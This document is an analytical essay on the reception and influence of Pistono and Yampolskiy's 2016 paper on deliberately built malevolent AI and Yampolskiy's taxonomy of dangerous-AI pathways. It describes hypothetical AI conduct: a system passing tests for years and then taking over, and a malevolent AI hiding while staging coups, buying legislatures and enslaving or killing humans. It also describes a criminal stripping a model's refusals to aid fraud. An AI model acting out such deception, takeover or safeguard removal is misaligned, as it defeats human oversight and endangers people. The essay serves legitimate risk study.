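# How Pistono and Yampolskiy's 2016 paper on malevolent AI was received and what it influenced

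## What the paper and the earlier taxonomy said

*Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, by Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy, is a short paper about people who might build a harmful artificial intelligence (AI) system on purpose. It appeared in May 2016, after a classification that Yampolskiy had posted alone in November 2015. The classification sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous by their cause and timing.

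Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who came to AI safety from computer security. Pistono signed the paper as an independent researcher and had already written a book on automation and unemployment, *Robots Will Steal Your Job, But That's OK* (2012). A profile on Digital.NYC describes Pistono as a social entrepreneur and journalist with a computer science degree from the University of Verona.

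Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, provided some of the funding. In the 2016 paper, only Yampolskiy thanks them, for a grant to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank whose executive director is Seth Baum. The taxonomy includes the same acknowledgment but omits GCRI. On FLI's website, Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (2016) gives the recommended amount as $100,000 and lists both papers as publications of the project. GCRI's announcement, *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*, credits a second funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, and lists Baum, Tony Barrett and Yampolskiy as the team, but not Pistono.

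In their 2016 paper, Pistono and Yampolskiy use "malevolent AI" (MAI) to mean an AI system that does serious harm. They start from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "friendly AI" and define its opposite, unfriendly AI, as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose effect on humanity would be negative. An AGI is a system that can solve problems of any kind. An unfriendly AI need not be hostile to anyone, since indifference to human needs is enough. Pistono and Yampolskiy are mostly concerned with malice in the people behind the system. Intentional misuse is a name for the harm that people cause deliberately by building, altering or using an AI system.

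### The taxonomy of pathways

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) became a workshop paper in February 2016, at a large AI conference in Phoenix, Arizona. It consists of a table and commentary. The table classifies AI systems by when and why they become dangerous. A system can turn dangerous pre-deployment, before anyone puts it into use, or post-deployment. Yampolskiy calls three of the four causes external. "On purpose" means that somebody acted deliberately, "by mistake" covers poor design, and "environment" covers miscellaneous cases involving the system's surroundings. The fourth cause, "independently", is internal and means that the system changes itself. Yampolskiy fills all eight cells of the table.

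| Cause | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military develops robot soldiers or cyber weapons | A hacker flips one sign in the formula that scores the system's work, and a program for curing cancer starts maximising cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system hears "wreck a nice beach" where the user meant "recognize speech" |
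| Environment | Researchers extract an unknown AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | A "seed" AI improves itself until it pursues its own goals | A superhuman system passes every test for years and then takes over |

Some cells in the table are much more speculative than others. Military drones and malware existed in 2015, but other entries, such as running junk DNA as if it were computer code, are included for completeness. Yampolskiy also concedes that the categories are less distinct than the table suggests. A system can acquire dangerous properties both before and after deployment, and he finds that distinction so blurry for a self-improving system that he would rather ask whether the system has surpassed human intelligence yet.

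Yampolskiy classifies some AIs as malevolent "by mistake" even though they do exactly what their builders wanted. He writes that the Islamic State might correctly build an AI to enforce Sharia law, which the West would consider malevolent, and that a Western AI enforcing liberal democracy would look malevolent to the other side. Whether an AI belongs in the "on purpose" row therefore depends partly on who is judging. The same problem arises with weapons, where Yampolskiy admits that somebody has to decide what is a malevolent AI and what is merely a more effective military system.

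### Why he put deliberate design first

Most AI safety research at the time dealt with poor design. Yampolskiy's main argument is that the field's most important problem is AI that people make malevolent on purpose. He reasons that someone who wants a dangerous system can build in all the faults an honest engineer might introduce by mistake, and can also choose goals no honest engineer would choose. Because purposeful design "can include all other types of unsafe modules", he concludes that it produces the most dangerous kind of AI and the hardest to defend against.

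If the premise holds, the worst system a malicious designer could build is at least as bad as the worst one a careless designer could build by accident. That claim is about severity, but the expected harm from each source also depends on how often it occurs, and inclusion has no bearing on frequency. If careless builds were a hundred times as common as malicious ones, malicious builds would have to do more than a hundred times as much harm on average to account for most of the total. The taxonomy has no figures for either side of this comparison.

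In *Fighting malevolent AI*, his June 2016 restatement for general readers in The Conversation, Yampolskiy writes that an AI made dangerous on purpose may well contain every other kind of fault too, and that the results of such design will probably be the worst of all. The first claim is about the faults a malicious AI would have if somebody built one, and it leaves open whether anybody will. He calls the science-fiction story in which machines become self-aware and rebel "perhaps the least likely" pathway. He considers deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and environmental causes all much more likely, but doesn't rank those three. Even this ranking is a little shaky, because the taxonomy counts growth from a self-improving seed among the most likely routes to superintelligence and then lists self-awareness among the dangers of that route.

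The premise also assumes a designer with the skill to produce any fault at will. A doomsday cult with no engineers cannot build what a rich laboratory might build by accident, so real malicious actors may well be unable to reproduce some of the worst accidents.

His reply to critics of AI safety research, whom he calls "AI risk deniers", holds up better. They had argued that the supposed dangers were side effects of particular implementations and might never appear in finished systems. Yampolskiy answers that this is no reassurance about a system whose builder wants it to be dangerous. He assumes only a capable person with a motive, which is a familiar assumption in computer security, and he himself calls AI safety a significant subfield of cybersecurity. He thinks that once AI is widespread, little could be done to defend against the dangers in either cell of the "on purpose" row, at least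 until deliberately creating malevolent AI is a crime.

### What the 2016 paper added

Pistono and Yampolskiy expanded that one row. They followed the practice of publishing exploits, which are methods for taking advantage of a flaw in software. Security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy held that this exchange between hackers and security experts keeps the whole system in balance. There were hundreds of AI safety papers on how to make a machine safe but, to their knowledge, none on how to make one malevolent. They set out to provide general guidelines for making a malevolent machine so that people working on safety would know what to guard against.

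Pistono and Yampolskiy begin by listing eleven kinds of actor who might want a malevolent AI. Militaries want dominance. Governments want to establish hegemony, control people or bring down other governments, and corporations want a monopoly. Villains want to take over the world. Malicious hackers want to steal information or resources or to destroy targets online. Doomsday cults want the end of the world, psychopaths want a place in the history books, criminals want a proxy to take on the risk and responsibility, and some depressed people might seek suicide by AI. The list ends with AI risk deniers who skip precautions to show that there is no danger, and unethical AI safety researchers who build problem systems to keep their funding.

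The authors call the list "very far from being comprehensive". They also don't sort it. Apart from remarking that competence will vary, they don't distinguish an army with a research budget from a lone person in despair. The deniers don't really belong on the list, since carelessness would put them in the "by mistake" row. The version Yampolskiy reprinted for The Conversation omits the villains and the depressed.

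The literature on AI risk recommends safety measures for any advanced project, and Pistono and Yampolskiy write that "simply inverting the advice" would often produce a dangerous system. Someone inverting the advice to test before release, for example, would connect an untested system to the internet. They would also give it unlimited information, including personal data from social networks such as Facebook, set it goals without checking for side effects, and put it in charge of power plants, financial markets or nuclear weapons. Pistono and Yampolskiy present these as errors that ill-informed designers would make with no bad intent, so here too the paper does not clearly separate malice from incompetence. They discuss two enabling conditions at greater length: the absence of an oversight board (a body of experts that reviews AI research proposals and can restrict dangerous ones) and closed-source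 software, whose code outsiders may not inspect or change.

The paper then turns to what an MAI would do once it existed, and mostly stops discussing the human builder. The system would sell its labour to companies more cheaply than any worker could, and in a decade or less it would control a network of corporations that dominates the market. The loss of more than half of all jobs would be "the least worrisome outcome". The system could also stage several coups at once, set governments against one another and stay hidden while they fight. It would buy influence over legislation through lobbying. Open military force is the last resort, because armies are hard to hide and a system that can wait has less conspicuous options. This autonomous agent with its own plans is much closer to the runaway superintelligence of older literature than to a weapon under someone's control. The paper returns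 to the owner only in its conclusion, which says that the damage will depend on whose bidding the system is doing.

That conclusion also ranks ten things a malevolent superintelligence might attempt, from least to most undesirable:

1. Seize resources such as money, land, water and computer hardware, and monopolise access to them.
2. Take political control of governments, corporations, professional societies and charities.
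3. Reveal information hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term refers to risks that arise from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.
4. Set up total surveillance, including surveillance of thought.
5. Force everyone to accept a brain implant through which it can control them.
6. Enslave humankind.
7. Torture humankind, perhaps without end by using simulated copies of people.
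8. Kill all humans, which the authors call "specicide".
9. Destroy or irreversibly change the planet, much of the solar system or the universe.
10. Do something worse that nobody has yet imagined.

The authors call the order subjective, and it isn't fully consistent. They describe the killing of all humans as "arguably the worst option for humans" because nobody can undo it, yet they rank two items as worse. They also rank endless torture as less bad than extinction, without giving a reason.

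The paper is conceptual, and Pistono and Yampolskiy ran no experiment, built no system and estimated no probability. This makes the comparison with exploits weak, since an exploit paper typically demonstrates a repeatable attack on an existing program. The grant project was supposed to be more quantitative. According to Kumar, it would map the steps towards superintelligence with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, and would estimate how likely each step was. Neither paper does this, but both were side products. In September 2016 the team was still working on its main model, in a document of about 100 pages.

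### Whether the subject was new

The 2016 paper makes two claims to novelty. The weaker one, in the conclusion, is that intentional malice in design "has not been addressed in scientific literature". The paper's own reference list contradicts this, because it includes the taxonomy, whose main argument is about intentional malice in design. The narrower claim, in the abstract and introduction, is that nothing had appeared on *how* to design a malevolent machine. Three earlier works that the taxonomy cites are the obvious places to check this claim, though the 2016 paper cites only one of them, by Alexey Turchin.

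The oldest work, *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001), is moral philosophy. Floridi and Sanders define artificial evil as evil that artificial agents produce, as distinct from the moral evil of responsible people and the natural evil of floods and earthquakes. They are most interested in autonomous programs whose makers no longer control them, so that harm occurs and nobody is to blame. Yampolskiy cites them when he introduces "artificial evil AI" as the product of deliberate design, which is nearly the opposite case. Their argument contains no instructions for building a harmful system.

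Turchin (2015), in *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*, comes closer. The map, posted on the forum LessWrong, arranges the ways AI could cause human extinction by stage: before the system starts to improve itself, during its rapid growth, and after it has taken over. Pistono and Yampolskiy borrow six examples from it, including a system that hacks computers to gain computing power and one that interprets commands literally. But Turchin made the map for people trying to build friendly AI, and its entries describe failures. A malicious reader could choose one to cause deliberately, much as the "inverted advice" idea suggests, though Turchin does not propose this in the map.

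The closest precedent is Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, which describes eleven possible top-level goals for an extremely powerful AI in rough order of increasing risk or malevolence. They range from preserving life and culture, through maximising intelligence and seeking pleasure, to maximising control and finally capital. Özkural includes the malevolent goals partly "to avoid building them", and Pistono and Yampolskiy gave the same justification for describing dangerous designs two years later. Their outlooks are otherwise very different. Özkural thinks it implausible that a badly programmed AI could end humanity and would rather people worried about humans who use robots for evil deeds, but does not explore who those humans might be. The paper also does not discuss how to implement any of the goals.

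Pistono and Yampolskiy also deliberately left out design details that would help malefactors, unless these were obvious or quickly fixable. Their narrow claim still holds, since none of the three earlier works is a guide to building a malevolent machine, but it is awkward because their own paper isn't a technical guide either. Unlike Özkural and Turchin, they listed people who might want such a machine and described the working conditions that would suit them.

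## How the press covered the paper in 2016

Pistono and Yampolskiy posted their paper online on 10 May 2016, and the first news stories followed within about ten days. By 20 May, MIT Technology Review had published an article under the paper's own subtitle, *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*. The technology news site SiliconANGLE cited Technology Review in *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016), published on the afternoon of 20 May. Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* credits the magazine New Scientist, which must therefore have covered the paper earlier. A blogger reposted the opening of the Popular Science article on 24 May as *The Worst That Artificial Intelligence Could Do* (2016), so both magazines had covered the paper within two weeks of its posting.

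In June Yampolskiy wrote about the work for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Phys.org carried the article on 13 June. Inverse ran the same text as *Fighting Malevolent A.I. With Cybersecurity*, and the World Economic Forum ran it as *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. All the dated stories came out before the paper appeared at an academic conference. Yampolskiy (2023), in the webinar slides *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来*, lists it under an ethics workshop at a large AI conference in New York on 9–15 July.

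There was less coverage than the number of stories suggests. SiliconANGLE relied on Technology Review's story and Popular Science relied on New Scientist's, so only two of the four newsrooms may have found the paper themselves. The four appearances in June were all the same article, written by one of the paper's authors.

The stories are good evidence that the paper got attention and of how editors chose to present it, but they are no evidence that it changed anyone's research or any policy. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Popular Science quotes an outside researcher, a company or an official, so their stories don't show whether anyone in a position to act on the paper had read it.

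### What each outlet took from it

Technology Review focused mainly on the working conditions that would favour a malevolent AI. In the passages that a user of the blogging site Steemit reposted, the writer's key point is that such a system is likely to emerge only in certain environments, and that the conclusions will be uncomfortable for "one or two companies". The writer then presents OpenAI, at that time a new nonprofit, as the most prominent open alternative to commercial secrecy, and notes that Elon Musk was backing it and had also part-funded Yampolskiy's work. Pistono and Yampolskiy praise OpenAI as a promising step but never mention Musk's backing. This was useful for readers to know, though it doesn't show that the money affected the argument.

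The same article makes the paper sound both a little more dramatic and a little more cautious than it is. Pistono and Yampolskiy quote an earlier passage by Yampolskiy about systems one serious design flaw away from disaster: Wall Street trading, nuclear plants, Social Security payments, credit histories and traffic lights. Technology Review keeps the nuclear plants and replaces the rest with air traffic control and life support.

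The article describes a cautious practice in computer security, in which experts share word of flaws within their own community "but not beyond" so that somebody can fix them before the news spreads. The paper's opening argument is about publishing exploits, which is a much more open practice. Pistono and Yampolskiy wait until the last paragraph to ask researchers to publish solutions before they release any problematic source code.

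SiliconANGLE focused on oversight and closed-source code. Its writer compared a malevolent AI to "a computer virus on steroids", noted that there were no known cases, and said the security industry could learn from the paper which warning signs to look for. The paper doesn't list any, although readers could work some out from the conditions it describes. The article's account of oversight is closer to the paper. A group building such a system would benefit if no global oversight board existed, and could spread conflicting information to make the public doubt the danger. The article added that this doubt would leave the board short of money, which isn't in the paper. It left out the second route Pistono and Yampolskiy describe, in which the group persuades one small country to stay out of a treaty against AGI.

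Kelsey Atherton, who covers military technology for Popular Science, covered more of the paper than SiliconANGLE did. He opens by contrasting the robots of *Battlestar Galactica*, *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* films, whose makers meant well, with a machine built to do harm. He justifies the research by comparing it with a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that asked the public to invent weapons at home because it is better to find threats in peacetime. He then discusses who might build such a machine and the harm it could do to jobs, governments and legislatures. He also notes that the fear of machines taking work is as old as *R.U.R.*, the 1921 Czech play that gave English the word "robot". The subheading also mentions famine, but the article doesn't discuss it.

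| Part of the paper | SiliconANGLE | Popular Science | The Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven kinds of actor | None | Seven | Nine |
| Missing oversight board | Main subject | One clause | Absent |
| Closed source as a danger | Main subject | One clause | Absent |
| Open source as a danger | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Effects on jobs, government, law and war | Absent | Main subject | Absent |
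| Ten ranked outcomes | None | None | Six, plus the unforeseen |

The fourth row of the table lists the most serious omission. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that closed source helps people who want to build a malevolent AI, but they admit that people without much technical skill could convert a safe open-source AI product into a malevolent one. They write that it is "unclear what the solution to prevent this would be". They think wider access might still do more good than harm, because more people have historically wanted to fix bugs than to exploit them, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

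SiliconANGLE came very close to quoting this passage. Its last quotation is about non-free software putting humanity at greater risk, and the reservation begins two sentences later in the same paragraph of the paper. A reader of SiliconANGLE would conclude that Pistono and Yampolskiy simply favoured open source. Popular Science gives the same impression more briefly. In The Conversation, Yampolskiy left out source code altogether, so he had no one-sided claim to qualify. The reposted part of the Technology Review article also omits the reservation, but the full article may include it.

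### Mistakes in the reporting

SiliconANGLE reports that Pistono and Yampolskiy "told MIT Technology Review" that preventing a global oversight board would improve a malicious group's chances. That sentence comes from their paper, as do the two that the site introduces with "said". The wording is accurate, so the error does limited harm, but a reader would think that reporters had interviewed Pistono and Yampolskiy and that they had stood by these claims under questioning.

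The site also places both men at the University of Louisville, where only Yampolskiy worked. The error probably came from Technology Review, which combined two affiliations in the phrase "independent researchers Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy from the University of Louisville". SiliconANGLE uses nearly the same phrase without the word "independent". Given this and the misplaced interview, its writer seems to have worked mostly from the Technology Review article. Atherton got the affiliations right but wrote that Musk partly funded the study, whereas the acknowledgement covers only Yampolskiy's work.

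The headlines misrepresented the paper more than the stories did. Technology Review dropped the words "Unethical Research" from the paper's title, which made it read like the title of a manual. SiliconANGLE announced a paper that "explains how to create" a malevolent AI, although Pistono and Yampolskiy had deliberately held back design details that would help someone do so. By June, a World Economic Forum headline described the researchers as "deliberately designing" the machine, although they weren't designing anything. In the article itself, Yampolskiy compares the work to medical research into how diseases arise and spread, and says that the goal is to fight the disease.

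The Forum also inserted a graphic into the article, with a description that contrasts scientists who condemn autonomous weapons with states "actively developing malevolent artificial intelligence". Yampolskiy does put militaries with robot soldiers first among the likely builders of such AI, but he predicts attempts and doesn't report that any state has a programme to build it.

Pistono and Yampolskiy are partly to blame. They chose the title, and in The Conversation Yampolskiy describes the paper as exploring "in depth just how a malevolent AI could be constructed". That description is generous, since the paper is short and its advice on construction is mostly safety advice reversed. An editor who had read only Yampolskiy's description could have written the Forum's headline in good faith.

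### Popular Science's objection

Atherton ended his Popular Science article by disagreeing with the paper. After discussing mass unemployment, a propaganda coup, bought legislatures, an engineered pathogen and the world's nuclear stockpiles, he wrote that all of it was "nothing worse than what humans have already done or threatened to do". He found some cold comfort in this, because it meant people had nothing to fear from machines that they shouldn't already fear from themselves.

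This is a fair comment on the scenarios he chose. Pistono and Yampolskiy took their examples of coups, lobbying and false information from human history, and they write that the damage might be unprecedented in history "or perhaps inspired by it". They would also accept much of the second half of the objection, since their paper is mainly about what malicious people might do with AI.

The paper answers Atherton, if at all, with the last item on its list of outcomes, the unforeseen dangers that a superintelligence might invent. Yampolskiy ends the Conversation article with the same possibility and calls it more worrying than the attacks he has just described. This rebuts Atherton's literal claim, which set an upper limit on the harm, because nobody can establish such a limit by going through the harms that people have thought of so far.

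This is a weak reason to be more afraid, though. It includes no estimate of probability. Nobody could give an example, because any example would be a danger that somebody had predicted. It also depends on a superintelligence, and a lone criminal or a doomsday cult would presumably have only a much less capable system.

The paper contains better answers, though Pistono and Yampolskiy don't present them as answers. A few lines above the unknown dangers, the same list includes compulsory brain implants, endless simulated torture and the destruction of much of the solar system. These are wildly speculative, but people have not done or threatened them "hundreds of times before", as Atherton says of his examples. He doesn't discuss them because he took those examples from the middle of the paper, not from the list at the end.

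Threatening something is also very different from doing it. Governments have threatened nuclear war, and humanity has survived. A machine that made a familiar threat easier to carry out would matter a great deal. The paper contains parts of this argument too. Its MAI stages several coups at once and gains control of legislatures with a fraction of the time and energy that other methods would take. If an MAI could do this, its efficiency and scale would be enough to undermine Atherton's reassurance, even without unimaginable dangers. But the paper asserts these advantages without demonstrating them, so we can say only that his conclusion doesn't follow from his examples.

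### How the authors promoted the work

Yampolskiy wrote in The Conversation for readers who had probably never heard of AI safety. He began with failures they might remember, such as market crashes caused by trading software and a chatbot that turned racist. He then wrote that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers were fully immersed in studying how more general AI systems might fail, and that only about a dozen of those had formal training in relevant fields such as cryptography or decision theory. He added that very few shared his own approach of studying malevolent AI.

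His lists are shorter than the paper's, with nine actors and six outcomes. He leaves out the destruction of the planet and moves the unknown dangers to the closing remarks, so extermination now comes last, which removes the paper's inconsistency about it. He also leaves out information hazards and brain implants.

He is also more confident in the article. In the paper, a malevolent superintelligence "may attempt" these things. In the article, straight after the entry on killing everyone, he tells readers to expect "these sorts of attacks in the future, and perhaps many of them". He gives no new evidence for the stronger wording. He also claims that the research lets its authors "profile potential perpetrators", but the paper has only one line on each type.

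The article's biggest cut is the paper's discussion of oversight boards and closed source, which had interested Technology Review and SiliconANGLE. Without it, readers learn who might build a malevolent AI and what it might do, but not which conditions Pistono and Yampolskiy thought would make one more likely. Three other sites reprinted the article, so this version appeared in the most places.

Pistono reproduced the whole paper, including the reservation about open source that the reporters had left out, in a post titled *I am Federico Pistono, AI researcher* on Steemit, a blockchain-based platform where readers reward posts by voting for them. In the post, he presents the paper as a response to warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, mentions the coverage in Technology Review and New Scientist, and asks whether this is the first scientific paper to appear on the platform.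 He also asks for upvotes and Bitcoin, advertises his book on automation, and announces a question-and-answer session to be held on 6 June on r/Futurology, a Reddit forum that he says has 6.2 million members.

Pistono had asked readers for their thoughts on the paper. One commenter joked that nobody should give the machine ideas, another mentioned *Terminator 2*, and others congratulated Pistono or wanted proof that the account was genuine. None of the comments shown beneath the post discusses the paper's arguments.

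## How researchers cited and reused the work

Other researchers have made more visible use of Yampolskiy's taxonomy than of the 2016 paper that followed it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of published classifications of AI risk, lists the taxonomy with 138 Google Scholar citations as of 21 November 2025. It ranked 17th among the 20 most cited works in the review's table, and was the oldest of the 20, with the fewest citations per year (about 15).

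That count covers citations of the taxonomy, not the 2016 paper. It is only a rough guide to the taxonomy's reception, because Google Scholar includes self-citations and Yampolskiy cites himself a lot.

### Citations from Yampolskiy's side

Yampolskiy cited both works himself later in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) summarises the taxonomy and the malevolent AI paper in its introduction, partly by reusing text from the Conversation article. The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke about the company's spelling checker.

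In the summary, Yampolskiy adds the claim that the 2016 paper "implied" that no safety mechanism is functional unless its designers meant it to resist attacks by malevolent humans. This goes further than the paper itself, in which he and Pistono asked safety researchers to think about malicious builders.

This seems too strong as a definition. A method that stops honest engineers from giving a system a harmful goal would still prevent accidents, even if a criminal could switch it off. The rule makes more sense for systems strangers can access, since somebody will eventually try to abuse them. Yampolskiy also argues in the same paper that every security system eventually fails. So "designed to resist" must mean something weaker than "able to resist", or no mechanism would qualify.

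The most interesting part of the paper is its timeline of 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016, which includes a false warning of nuclear attack, a stock market crash and a patrol robot that collided with a child. Yampolskiy deliberately left out hacking and other intentional causes, so the timeline has no cases of AI made malevolent on purpose, which he repeats is the most dangerous kind. He still predicts that both accidents and premeditated incidents will become more frequent and severe as AI becomes more capable. The timeline gives no support to the prediction about premeditated incidents and only some to the one about accidents, since 16 hand-picked entries are weak evidence for a trend.

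Accidents are also hard to distinguish from malice. The last entry in the timeline is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became verbally abusive on Twitter. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a paper on machine ethics, discusses Tay in its section on dangerous and deliberately unethical AI.

That section also cites Pistono and Yampolskiy. It distinguishes two ways to abuse AI, hacking an existing system and deliberately creating an unethical one, which correspond closely to the two cells of the taxonomy's "on purpose" row. It then repeats, almost word for word, the 2016 paper's sentence about the diverse agents who might try to create malevolent AI. Yampolskiy very probably wrote this part, so I would count it as a self-citation. Most of the works cited around these passages are his, including the one with the spelling checker.

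These two papers are evidence that Yampolskiy kept using the idea, but not that he persuaded anyone else. Two papers are a small sample, though, and other researchers may well have cited the work. The section on unethical AI credits one outside source, a 2016 work by Vanderelst and Winfield, for the possibility of deliberately unethical machines, so other people were thinking about the problem at the same time.

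### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) cites neither the 2016 paper nor the taxonomy, though it is the natural place to look for the paper's influence on the wider field. Its 26 authors come from universities, research institutes and companies, and include Yampolskiy. He is listed 25th in order of contribution, so his part was probably small. The only work of his in the references is a 2017 Harvard Business Review article about AI and cybersecurity.

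Brundage and colleagues write that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed AI and malicious intent, and that the AI safety literature deals with unintended harm. Pistono and Yampolskiy had described the literature in much the same way two years earlier. One of them also co-wrote the Brundage report, but it doesn't mention their attempt to fill the gap. The omission is defensible, since their paper was short and not a comprehensive analysis.

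The 2016 paper could also have influenced the report through conversation. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", and Yampolskiy was one of its 36 listed participants. The organisers held it under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the published record can't show whether he brought up the paper there.

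The report's subject matter is also quite different. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They largely left out AI that exceeds human ability, and they excluded mass unemployment, the first social harm that Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss. Their attackers are people who use an AI system, or compromise someone else's, to undermine another party's security. Criminals might clone a voice to impersonate someone, a government might use AI to analyse surveillance data, and other attackers might crash self-driving cars or direct a swarm of thousands of tiny drones.

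They also explain why AI would help an attacker, which the 2016 paper mostly doesn't. Spear phishing, for example, means sending a fraudulent message tailored to its victim. Tailoring takes work, so attackers traditionally had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and sending many crude ones. Software that does the research and writing removes much of that trade-off, so more people can carry out the attack, more often and against more targets.

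Pistono and Yampolskiy say little about the stages between a malicious builder and a system that acts by itself, in which a person uses a modest tool to do somewhat more damage than before. The 2018 argument depends only on a familiar crime becoming cheaper. It is easier to test, and I think it better explains how misuse would begin.

Both works borrow from computer security. Brundage and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which experts attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. This is closer to real exploit research than anything in the 2016 paper, but it was already common in cybersecurity and the military, so they could have recommended it without the 2016 paper.

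### How the AI Risk Repository adapted the taxonomy

The evidence for the taxonomy's influence is much better. Slattery and colleagues say they started from it, and they document each change they made. They wanted a common reference for a field in which researchers disagree about what to call each risk and what each term means. They collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, extracted 1,725 risks from them, and built one classification by cause and another by type of harm.

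Yampolskiy is not among the ten authors, though there are some loose connections. One author is affiliated with FLI, and the project's funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also supported the GCRI project that produced the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the research. They chose the taxonomy because it was simple and comprehensive, defined its categories well enough, and was highly cited, with 116 citations at the time.

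They used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to sort their data with an existing framework, note what doesn't fit, and revise the framework until it works. The team first tried to translate all eight of Yampolskiy's cells into separate codes for cause, intent and timing, then revised the codes in three rounds.

In the first round, three coders found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause, and replaced it with "actor". They also moved "environment" out of the codes for intent, since coders were using it to mean that nobody had acted. In the second round, the team cut each axis to two main options plus "other". In the third, an expert reviewer objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor, and the team changed the word to "entity".

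The final scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, classifies risks by who or what caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Yampolskiy had never defined deployment, so the team took it to mean the point when end users, not just developers, are using the product. The table lists his four causes alongside the first translation and the closest matches in the final scheme.

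| Yampolskiy's cause | First translation | Closest match in the final scheme |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | External, intentional | Human, intentional |
| By mistake | External, unintentional | Human, unintentional |
| Environment | External, environmental | Other, unintentional |
| Independently | Internal, unintentional | AI, intentional or unintentional |

The last row is the most important change. In Yampolskiy's table, only people act "on purpose", and a machine that turns against humanity is classified under "independently", whatever its goal. The first translation classified such cases as unintentional. Once the team had separated entity from intent, they could record that an AI system caused harm as an expected result of pursuing its own goal. They coded about half of the risks about AI systems with conflicting goals this way.

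The team kept the timing axis almost unchanged, adding only "other". It is hard to know how much of the rest came from Yampolskiy. Who caused a harm, whether they meant to and when it happened are obvious questions to ask, so a team that started from another framework might have arrived at similar axes. But this team started from his framework and credits him for it.

The 2016 paper gets no such credit and isn't among the 74 documents. It might not have qualified, because the team excluded documents that deal with only one category of risk. The taxonomy is included, but the team found that it covers only four of their 24 types of harm, compared with a median of eight. Oddly, they didn't place any of it under cyberattacks and weapons, although its first cell is about robot soldiers and cyber weapons.

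### What the coded risks show about intentional harm

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause. Most of the others were too vague or didn't count as risks. They attributed 38% to humans and 42% to AI systems, and put the rest under "other". They coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional; intent was unclear in the sources for the remaining 30%.

The 35% uses a definition of intentional risk that is much wider than malicious harm. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The one pursuing the goal can be an AI system, or a company that replaces its workers with software knowing they will lose their jobs.

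Combining the axes matches more closely what Yampolskiy meant by "on purpose". Intentional harm by humans after deployment accounts for 18% of the coded risks, more than any other combination, compared with 2% for intentional harm by humans before deployment. Another 3% is intentional harm by humans where the timing is unclear or covers both stages.

Researchers on AI risk write a lot about people who misuse finished systems and very little about people who build harmful ones, the main subject of Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper. Slattery and colleagues note that human-caused risks before deployment receive little attention. The gap that the 2016 paper was meant to fill largely remained ten years later. This could mean that the field has neglected a real danger, or that most malicious people have no reason to build a system when they can use someone else's.

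The percentages don't show which is right, because they count the risks authors chose to list, not how often those risks occur. An author who divides fraud into ten entries adds ten risks to the total. One person coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other coders would agree. The database also omits likelihood and severity, so it can't be used to test Yampolskiy's claim about purposeful design.

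### From the Repository to ASTRA

Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) almost certainly took the taxonomy's three axes from the Repository. In *ASTRA*, they classify AI safety risks for India, using cases from education and lending, and they sort causes by timing, "stakeholder/entity" and intent. They write that the Repository, among other sources, informed their terminology, and they call it "a strong template" for linking causes to types of harm. Several of their categories also have nearly the same names as the Repository's, including the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort".

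ASTRA doesn't cite Yampolskiy, so his influence on the work is indirect, and its authors may not have been aware of it. They also changed what they borrowed, dividing timing into three stages (development, deployment and usage) and typically naming either the AI system or its end user as the responsible party.

Aggarwal and colleagues' framework descends from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, but it would exclude the case he considered most important, a malevolent AI that works as planned. It counts only hazards that come from design flaws as safety risks, so it leaves out intended harms such as the use of autonomous weapons in war, where the system does what its designers wanted. Aggarwal and colleagues also set aside superintelligence as too speculative for India's present systems.

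### One crime in three schemes

Suppose a criminal downloads a released language model, alters it so it no longer refuses to help with fraud, and uses it to write messages that trick people into sending money.

| Question | Yampolskiy's taxonomy | AI Risk Repository | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | An external cause | Human | End user |
| Was it intended? | Yes, "on purpose" | Intentional | Intentional |
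| When did it happen? | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Usage |

Yampolskiy's classification puts the crime in the same cell as a hacker making a cancer-curing program maximise cancer. The Repository's second classification adds the type of harm, which here is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The example is typical of that category, in which Slattery and colleagues coded 77% of the risks as both human-caused and intentional, and 94% as post-deployment.

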